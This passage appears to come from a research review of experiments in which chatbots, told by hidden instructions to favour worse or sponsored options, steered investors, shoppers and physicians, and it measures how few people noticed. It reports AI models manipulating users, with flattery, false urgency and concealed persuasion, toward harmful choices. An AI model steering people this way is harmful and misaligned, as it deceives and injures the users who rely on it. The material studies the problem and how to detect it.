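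The experiment paid real money, but very little of it depended on the choice of provider. The payoff formula implies that choosing the wrong provider cost an investor at most about nine pence on average, and under six pence if she had put everything into the fund. The experiment is therefore a fairly good model of slightly poor advice, where each loss is too small to be worth much thought, but a weaker guide to what people would do with a pension.

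These figures also show why the comparison group matters. If a chatbot promoted the worse provider in one conversation out of ten and the better provider in the rest, and people responded as they did here, about 82% of its users would choose well, compared with 64% of people without advice. The chatbot would have to promote the worse provider in about 45% of conversations before its users did worse than people without advice. A chatbot that steers people quite often could therefore pass an evaluation that compares users with non-users, because the benefit of its honest answers outweighs the harm from the others.

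The researchers ran the no-advice and chatbot versions on different days instead of randomly assigning people to them, which weakens the comparison between the two versions. Adjusting for education, financial literacy and other characteristics changed the two estimates by two points or less, so the weakness probably matters little. It doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of chatbot users, because the provider the chatbot promoted was chosen at random.

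*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of advice but used imaginary choices. Each of the 233 participants considered three decisions, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, an online clothing shop) or about personal problems (low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend, criticism at work). Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers wrote to be the best. The harmful options for purchases included a product that did not exist and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

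One version of the model had instructions to act for the user's benefit. A second had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user came to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. All three received the user's personality profile.

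After a conversation with the neutral model, 28.3% of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option, compared with 61.4% for the model with only the hidden score and 59.6% for the model that also had a list of tactics. For personal problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. About 48% of purchase decisions ended with the best option after the neutral model and about 15% after the model with only the hidden score, counting both people who switched to that option and people who stayed with it. The list of tactics made no measurable difference to these decisions, so a company would not need expertise in persuasion to get this effect.

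The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The preprint counts a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, although such a person may be no worse off than before. Its abstract also gives the neutral model's rate for purchases as 35.8%, but its results section and detailed table give 28.3%. The journal version appeared in *PNAS* on 14 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), it reports that the hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. A rise from 28% to 66% multiplies the odds by five, although it only slightly more than doubles the rate. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems, compared with about 33 and 30 in the preprint. Both versions find a substantial effect in the same direction.

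The personal problems also have no indisputable best answer. The researchers chose active coping as the best answer, such as taking specific steps and seeking support, because the psychological literature links it to better mental health. That standard is reasonable for people in general, but it may not suit every quarrel with a friend.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used a setting closer to ordinary shopping. They asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose a Kindle book that they would actually receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among participants who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61.2%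 did.

The researchers divided participants among five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between the models. But in the flight-booking tests, models differed greatly in how often they favoured the sponsor. These results could both be explained if models differ mostly in how readily they promote a sponsor when the prompt makes it optional, and much less in how well they persuade when the operator requires it.

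The researchers assigned sponsors to books at random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and choosing one was not in itself a mistake. To measure how much participants valued their choice, the researchers offered them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. When participants then learned which books had been sponsored and could decide again, most who had kept their book still did. The share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points after active persuasion and by about 1 point after search. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect purchases on a large scale. It gives little sign that these buyers lost anything, though any loss would depend on what the sponsor was selling.

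Specialists follow an AI's preferences too, at least when the right answer is open to debate. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The participants analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible ways to proceed, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would honestly argue for. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence.

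The agent's preferences on these four technical choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had a much smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The specialists may have been more careful with the conclusion than with the steps that led to it. This is tentative, because the analysis was exploratory and included only 50 people, but it suggests that a user who scrutinises only an assistant's final recommendation may miss its influence on the earlier steps. Nobody in this study received harmful advice, since both options were defensible each time. Trials with doctors test whether specialists catch wrong advice.

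### Whether people notice

Salvi and colleagues measured most directly whether people notice steering. After choosing a book, participants said whether the system had seemed biased, and those who said yes named the products they thought it had favoured. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported a bias, and about 80% of the products they named were sponsored. The researchers combined the two figures into a score called detection accuracy, counting people who reported no bias as zero, and it came to 17.9%. The score was low mainly because most participants reported no bias.

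Measuring suspicion without this second question would have been misleading. In the search condition, detection accuracy was 2.9%, and people who reported a bias were right about a quarter of the time, which is close to guessing. Together, these figures imply that about 12% of participants in that condition thought the system was biased. In another condition, where the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion, 14.6% thought so, only slightly more. The study had no group without sponsored products, so it did not measure how many people would suspect an impartial assistant of bias.

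The score can also understate what people noticed. In another condition, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled those products "Sponsored", but detection accuracy was only 35.1%. Nearly two thirds of people are unlikely to have missed both the warning and the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought of sponsorship when the survey asked about bias. If so, some people in the other conditions may have noticed the sales pitch without considering it bias.

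Sabour and colleagues asked participants for general impressions, without asking about hidden motives, and counted those who mentioned something suspicious. For purchases, 13.2% did so after talking to the simple manipulative model, 28.9% after the manipulative model with tactics, and none after the neutral model. For personal problems, the rates were 8.1% and 9.8% for the two manipulative models, not clearly different from the 2.6% for the neutral model. Each group had about forty people, so 13.2% is five people. The figures exclude anyone who had a suspicion but didn't write it down.

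Most participants also found the manipulative models helpful, even though these models were working against them. In the purchases, 86.8% called the simple manipulative model helpful and 78.9% the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral model. In the personal problems, the figures were 86.5%, 75.6% and 87.2%. Users may still have found the manipulative models less helpful than the neutral one. All four ratings of the manipulative models were lower, and with groups this small, a real difference of ten points could easily go undetected.

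Greubel and colleagues, who used larger samples, did find a difference. Investors rated their satisfaction with the chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A company with thousands of ratings could detect a gap of this size, and the researchers suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a review. An individual user has only her own impression to go on, and a rating of 3.75 suggests she is fairly content.

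People can also forget or fail to mention that an adviser influenced them, even when they knew they were using one. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked their specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Asking users afterwards whether the assistant affected their decision is therefore unlikely to reveal how much it did. An auditor would learn more by randomly varying the advice and observing whether decisions change with it.

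### Steering gets weaker when the model hides it

Salvi and colleagues came closest to testing subtly harmful advice when they told the chatbot to promote sponsored books without letting the user notice. Detection accuracy fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. Concealment cut the effect of the steering, relative to the search engine, from about 39 percentage points to 18.

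A plausible reason is that enthusiastic, one-sided praise both persuades people to buy the book and makes the steering easier to notice, so toning it down weakens both effects. The results from Sabour and colleagues fit this loosely. Their list of tactics did not lead to more harmful decisions, but more people made suspicious comments about the purchases when it was used (eleven instead of five, a difference that could be chance).

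This suggests that steering has to be less influential to go unnoticed, which is reassuring for a single conversation. It is less reassuring over many conversations, because an effect of 18 percentage points is still large, and an operator might prefer a smaller effect on customers who keep coming back to a larger one on customers who become suspicious and leave. Participants in these experiments had no chance to come back or leave, so whether concealment benefits operators in the long run is a guess.

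### Telling people about the conflict of interest

If people rarely notice steering, the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. Two of the experiments tried this, with disappointing results.

Greubel and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment with another 600 investors, in which they introduced the chatbot as a service of the investor's bank, played by another participant. Investors learned that this person would receive a bonus depending on which provider they chose. The researchers expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical, but it made no clear difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of investors chose well, compared with 34.4% without the disclosure. When it promoted the better one, 90.0% did, compared with 87.2%.

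But the disclosure left out the most useful information, which was how large the bonus was (£2.50, far more than the few pence investors stood to lose) and which provider would earn it. An investor who distrusted the bank still couldn't tell which way the advice was biased, so she couldn't correct for it. The result is strong evidence against a vague notice that the adviser may benefit from the customer's decision, but much weaker evidence against a notice that the adviser earns more if the customer picks a particular fund. Even for the vague notice, a reduction in harm of about nine percentage points is within the margin of error.

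In the book experiment, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book when those books were labelled "Sponsored" and a warning was shown, compared with 61.2% without the label and warning. The difference was not statistically significant. Given the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the share in the search condition.

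This result may partly reflect sensible choices. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored book was probably no worse than the others, and a reader who knew about the sponsor but heard a good case for the book may have had good reason to take it. The same label might have more effect on a product that is visibly overpriced. Greubel and colleagues tested a definitely worse product with a vague disclosure, while Salvi and colleagues tested a specific disclosure without a definitely worse product. The missing experiment would combine a definitely worse option with a notice identifying it as the one the operator profits from.

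OpenAI says that it labels ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers. Neither experiment tested a labelled ad next to an impartial answer. In the book experiment, the label appeared beside products that the chatbot itself was promoting. Greubel and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act generally requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves. Warning tools that do more than display a notice, for instance by examining the conversation, are a different kind of remedy.

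### Where steering had little effect

In one condition of the book experiment, a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of participants chose one. This is above chance, but not significantly above the 22.4% for the search engine. Position alone therefore seems to matter much less than what the assistant says about a product. This is somewhat reassuring about assistants that sell placement without changing their wording, but even an effect of a few percentage points would be worth money to a sponsor and almost impossible for users to notice.

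A substantial minority also resisted the strongest steering. About a third of investors chose the better provider even though the chatbot promoted the worse one. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, people stuck with the best option more often for personal problems than for purchases, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement more about a friend than about a fitness tracker. Even so, their rate of harmful decisions on personal problems rose by more than they might have expected.

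AI may also be little better at steering people than a human with the same incentive. Greubel and colleagues paid some participants a commission to act as advisers. Ordinary people in this role were clearly less effective than the chatbot. When they promoted the worse provider, 48.8% of investors still chose well, compared with 34.8% when the chatbot did so (combining the versions with and without a bank). The figure was 38.4% for participants who said they worked as financial advisers, but that group had just 200 investors, so the comparison is rough. These results suggest that a steered assistant is dangerous less because it is superhumanly persuasive than because it can talk to so many people at once.

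People probably follow advice less often in daily life than in experiments. These investors had to send the chatbot at least one message, and the participants of Sabour and colleagues had to talk to theirs for at least ten turns. Outside the laboratory, many people never consult an adviser, or consult one and do nothing. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2012 field study by Bhattacharya and co-authors on how few investors take up even unbiased financial advice. The rates above describe people who had already asked for advice. That group matters most for this subject, but its rates should not be applied to everyone who has a chatbot on their phone.

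An assistant that nobody has told to steer people may affect them differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot slightly reduced people's errors even though it flattered them. Its biased advice also contained useful information, whereas the models in the steering experiments were steering people toward a particular result.

| Experiment | Is the best option known? | Comparison | How many people it moved | How many noticed | Main weakness |
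|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues, index funds | Yes, by arithmetic | No advice; promoted provider drawn at random | 34.4% chose well when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, against 63.7% without advice | No direct measure; satisfaction of 3.75 out of 5, against 4.08 after good advice | The wrong choice cost only a few pence |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases and personal problems | In the researchers' judgement | Neutral chatbot | Harmful shifts in 61.4% of purchases, against 28.3%; in 42.3% of personal problems, against 12.8% | 13.2% and 8.1% mentioned signs of influence unprompted | Imaginary choices and small groups |
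| Salvi and colleagues, ebooks | No | Search engine | 61.2% chose a sponsored book, or 40.7% when the chatbot hid its aim, against 22.4% | Detection accuracy of 17.9%, or 9.5% when the chatbot hid its aim | Sponsored books were no worse than others |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues, data analysis | No, both options were defensible | Coin flip for the agent's preference | 86% of technical choices followed the agent, against 50% by chance | 15% mentioned the agent when justifying their choices | Only 50 people, and no harmful advice |

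(The rows for the index funds and for Sabour and colleagues give the results for the simplest version of the steering, without a disclosure or a list of tactics.)

### What one session can show

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model which way to steer. The results therefore show how an assistant with a hidden objective affects users, but not how many assistants have one. They apply most directly to an operator who writes an instruction to steer users into a system prompt. Sycophancy or flawed training data would probably produce a weaker and less consistent bias, which might influence people less but would also be harder to notice.

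The experiments also covered only a single session, in which the model steered as hard as its instructions allowed. An assistant that recommends a slightly overpriced dishwasher once a year applies much less pressure, and to someone who has had years of good advice from it. Her trust might make her easier to steer, or she might be more likely to notice the steering because she has more chances to do so over time. Sabour and colleagues found that harmful shifts in the personal problems became somewhat more common from the first decision to the third, which would fit the first possibility, but the trend was not statistically significant and covered about an hour. Greubel and colleagues think that experience could make people either more discerning about AI advice or more reliant on it. Only experiments with repeated advice can show which happens.

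## Testing whether doctors catch harmful advice

Apart from the data analysts, the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of what they were choosing. Doctors do have special knowledge of the treatments an AI suggests, and many safeguards depend on them spotting a bad suggestion. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that clinicians remain the last line of defence against medical AI's mistakes, whether a central regulator or the hospital oversees it. Christopher Myers, a professor quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), calls this burden almost superhuman, because doctors must rely on AI to reduce errors and also decide when to overrule it.

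In a survey of 3,379 American doctors by the physicians' network Doximity, reported by Inc. Russia, 85% already used AI at work at least once a week, and two thirds regularly checked its medical information themselves. Recent trials suggest that doctors miss many errors when they check.

### Advice steered toward harm

The most direct test comes from Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions. The physicians made diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them toward harmful options and the other toward correct ones. A consensus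 of experts determined which options were harmful and which were correct.

When the model steered toward harm, physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time, compared with 2% when it steered toward the correct options. Their share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version and 21 with the helpful one. More experience did not clearly protect physicians. The drop in correct decisions is about as large as the one among the fund investors.

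Correct decisions fell by 58 percentage points, while harmful ones rose by 47. Decisions that were neither correct nor harmful rose by the other 11 points, and these are probably the closest thing in this study to slightly poor choices.

Some physicians seem to have resisted the harmful advice. Thirty-five avoided harmful decisions altogether, whereas only about six would have if every decision had carried the same 49% risk. This estimate assumes that the study's 2,485 decisions, about eleven per physician, were split equally between the two versions of the AI, so that each physician made five or six with each. The 35 may have trusted the AI less or consulted it less, but experience doesn't seem to explain the difference.

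Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. The other 49 reported something unusual, but only two physicians in the whole study suspected systematic steering or manipulation. When an AI's advice is repeatedly wrong, a doctor who takes an odd suggestion for an ordinary mistake may reject it and still trust the next one.

Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the study used written cases and that the preprint has not been peer reviewed. Every physician had an AI in both conditions, so the results compare bad advice with good advice but don't show how the physicians would have done without one. The harmful options were also bad enough that experts agreed they were harmful. Doctors would probably find a subtler bias even harder to notice, but it might also change fewer decisions, as happened when the book-selling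 chatbot hid its aim.

### Errors that favour nobody

A group led by Ihsan Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences studied advice that was sometimes wrong but did not favor any company or product. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

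*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that worsened over the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received. A doctor who compared the answer with the case notes could have caught the error.

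The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians with flawed suggestions also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases instead of 90.5%. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If that advice helped both groups equally, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points, twice the overall difference. The loss was probably larger still among those who read the suggestions, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

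Bihorac points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone took the course. It does show that training of this kind is not enough. The planted errors are a reasonable proxy for a model's unintentional mistakes.

### Why experts go along

Researchers use the term *automation bias* for this tendency to accept a machine's recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research, from which it later spread to medicine.

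The clearest estimate in the review comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

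Experience therefore gave some protection here, whereas Barrit and colleagues found no clear sign of it. One possible reason is that a radiologist can recheck the image and see that the rating is wrong, while a conversational model can give reasons and respond to doubts, so a doctor who objects at first may still be persuaded. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of advice on the same cases.

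An AI's reasons for a diagnosis could weaken a doctor's own check. Normally she starts from the findings and asks which disease would explain them all. If the AI offers a diagnosis with an argument, she may only ask whether the argument is sound. The diagnosis can be wrong even when every statement in the argument is true, because the argument leaves out the finding that counts against the diagnosis. Trouble swallowing fits ALS, for example, but the antibodies in the woman's blood pointed to a different disease.

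Fluent writing may make the problem worse. A colleague who explains a case clearly has usually understood it, but a model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. The review calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Two other studies are consistent with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong explanations had much less influence on participants with more clinical training, but still had some. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-written summaries of invented research persuaded acute-care doctors to act on them.

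Explaining the AI's predictions does not reliably restore clinicians' accuracy either. Bihorac cites a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy to 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. The study is especially relevant to steady bias because the model's errors were consistent and the clinicians had a chance to see where they came from.

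An obvious defence is for doctors to make up their minds before they ask the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians to compare giving their own opinion first with seeing the AI's first. Bihorac reports that reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, which is not a significant difference. She also describes an experiment with recorded heart sounds, in which 48 physicians used an AI that became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

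A doctor who goes first may even be falsely reassured if she tells the AI what she thinks. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it answered first. In *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 variants of leading models and found that a clinician's input could make their decisions better or worse. An AI's agreement is therefore a poor check on a doctor's view if the AI has already heard it.

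### A warning attached to each answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to make doctors more alert to wrong answers. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained serious errors, this time for all the physicians. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and a rating of each suggestion, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three models from different families.

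The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real benefit could be small or substantial. In the earlier trial, flawed suggestions had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, though that trial used an older model and different participants.

Because everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't separate their effects. The case-specific rating probably did more, since a doctor can't tell from a general accuracy figure which of six answers are wrong. A high benchmark figure might even make doctors trust the wrong answers.

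The rating should also work against some steered advice, if the operator doesn't control the rating models and they don't share the same bias. It is less likely to catch a slight bias. If an assistant recommends an acceptable drug when another would have been a little better, three independent models may all rate the answer as accurate, and the doctor will see a green light.

### From written cases to patients

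Most randomised studies of AI diagnostic support have used static written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. Doctors in real practice could be better at catching errors because they can examine the patient, order another test and ask a colleague, and because they have more at stake. They could also be worse because they are tired and interrupted, and because they see bad suggestions less often than participants in a trial where half the suggestions are wrong. Rare errors are probably harder to stay alert for.

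Evidence from working clinics suggests that these extra checks leave many errors uncaught. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that had built an AI tool into their electronic records. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. No one had steered the tool to make these errors, and a recommendation's appearance in a note doesn't prove that the patient received the treatment. The tool also fully removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 encounters, so it may well have done more good than harm.

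The same review found that the tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. A clinic that checked only guideline compliance would have thought the tool almost perfect.

A study of drug advertising shows how biased advice could stay within such guidelines. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested 12 models on 33 clinical scenarios, sometimes placing an advertisement for one of the drugs before the case. The advertisement didn't ask the model to recommend anything, but it raised the rate at which models chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%. Models mostly kept to drugs that the guidelines allow, and advertisements for ineffective or clearly less suitable drugs had no significant effect. Only 29.9% of the longer answers mentioned the advertisement. The study tested models, so it doesn't show that any doctor's prescriptions changed.

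If a hospital's prescriptions did shift by that much, review by a colleague or pharmacist would catch almost none of this bias. The reviewer would probably stop a dangerous dose, and would catch many of the gross errors in the trials above, but she would have no reason to question an accepted drug. If she consulted the same assistant, it might well recommend the same drug.

A single patient's record wouldn't reveal it either, but many records could. To meet the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital would need about 240 suitable patients from before the shift and 240 from after it. A doctor who sees one such patient a week would take more than four years to collect each group, while fifty such doctors would take about five weeks.

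Patient outcomes are a much weaker check. If the advertised drug helps 67 patients in 100 and the alternative helps 70, moving 12.6% of patients to the worse drug would lower the overall success rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The hospital would need more than 200,000 patients in each group to detect that drop by the same standards, and no doctor could notice it from her own patients.

Prescription totals are therefore the most promising of these checks for detecting a small, steady bias, but somebody has to compare them. They would also have to find out why the totals changed, since a new guideline or a lower price could cause the same shift as a biased assistant.

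## Testing whether users learn from repeated bad advice

A hospital can compare its prescription totals, but someone at home can judge an assistant only from her own experience. If people learned to distrust an assistant that gave them bad advice, it would gradually lose its influence, which would limit the harm. Most of the steering experiments ended before participants had seen much advice to judge. Studies that followed people over a series of answers suggest that they can learn, but mainly when someone tells them which answers were wrong.

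### Five conversations with the same adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people an adviser with a controlled track record and measured how much that record mattered. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants got about half right, no better than guessing.

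Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave each participant a record to judge it by. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

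In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the last question was one they felt unsure about. An adviser that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95% of them, compared with 80% for one that had been right in two and 61% for one that had been wrong in all four. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance. The feedback clearly helped, but most students still followed the adviser that had always been wrong.

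The second experiment repeated this with 128 students but gave them no feedback. The adviser's record no longer made a difference, and the three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of participants.

Because those two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. It also made the adviser's task much harder. For the last question, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That ten-point difference is within the margin of error, so without feedback, the adviser's four earlier wrong answers had no detectable effect on its influence.

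| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant confidently had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant confidently had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
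| 4, AI adviser | One the participant was confident about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | One the participant was confident about, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

(The percentages show how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the last question.)

In the third experiment, feedback protected students from the adviser that was always wrong, but it made them more likely to follow bad advice from the adviser that had previously been right. The two rows for that experiment show that this adviser talked 67% of students out of a correct answer when feedback had confirmed its record, compared with 38% without feedback. With roughly fifty people in each group, a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. A subtly biased assistant is also right most of the time, so feedback on its ordinary answers might mainly teach users to trust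 it. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' model of expert markets, customers who meet more honest experts become easier to cheat.

Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation. Hints were much less persuasive, at 17% overall compared with 42% for conversations. But feedback also changed how people responded to hints, with 25% following the hint when earlier ones had been right and 6% when earlier ones had been wrong. People therefore seem to learn mainly whether a source tends to be right, which they can do without any rapport.

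### Noticing an error without distrusting the adviser

Participants without feedback had some ability to recognize bad advice. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for the false one. In the second experiment, they also estimated afterwards that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others. Yet on the last question, they followed the bad adviser as readily as the good one.

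Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Something similar may have happened to the neurocritical care physicians who found the AI's suggestions odd but almost never suspected they were being steered. Rejecting one piece of bad advice doesn't protect people from the next if they judge it without considering the first.

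Feedback didn't reveal the adviser's motive either. In the first experiment, students who had learned that the adviser was wrong every time rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. They gave honest error 5.7 and an instruction to mislead them 5.9, practically the same rating. The right response depends on the cause. If an assistant is weak at physics, a user can ask it about other subjects instead, but an assistant with a hidden objective may mislead her on any topic where that objective applies.

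### When the truth has an advantage

Across the four experiments, the AI was less persuasive when it argued for false claims, but only with people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that for someone 50% confident in her answer, the AI was about 1 percentage point more persuasive when it argued for the truth. For someone 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points, almost entirely because people who were confident and correct were much harder to mislead.

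This protection is weakest where people most need advice, since outside an experiment they presumably ask about the things they are least sure of. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject resisted no better than others, which fits the finding that experience did not clearly protect doctors. Participants who said they enjoy thinking hard were slightly more resistant.

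### Human advisers

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited American adults online and had some of them talk to another participant instead of the AI, which was now GPT-5. They gave everyone feedback but didn't tell anyone which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The difference was already there in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them in that conversation, 83% of people gave in to the AI and 50% to the human.

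A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which are not clearly different. But these advisers were laypeople defending an answer the researchers had assigned. Even when that answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI, and a correct answer with a bad explanation does little to build trust. The experiment shows that people trust an AI more than a poorly informed stranger, but a family doctor or financial planner might do far better than these advisers did.

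Jones and colleagues found only weak evidence for the common worry that people come to trust an assistant more over years of use, because trust in the AI was high from the start and had little room to grow. People mostly lost trust after feedback showed that the AI had been wrong. If this holds outside the laboratory, a new user is already about as easy to mislead as a long-time one.

The findings may not hold outside the experiments, which gave each person five short conversations in one session and paid nothing for correct answers. The bad advice was also simply false, and about half of the participants in the first three experiments learned the correct answer within minutes. Someone whose assistant recommends a slightly worse fund sees no clear error and gets no clear correction. She would probably learn even less than the participants who got no feedback, but this extrapolates from five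 wrong answers to years of slightly poor ones.

### Longer series of answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 participants a series of 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked them to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong and came with explanations designed to persuade, some of which cited textbooks or statistics. The other ten were right. Participants most often said they had judged an answer by its explanation, and in those cases their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones.

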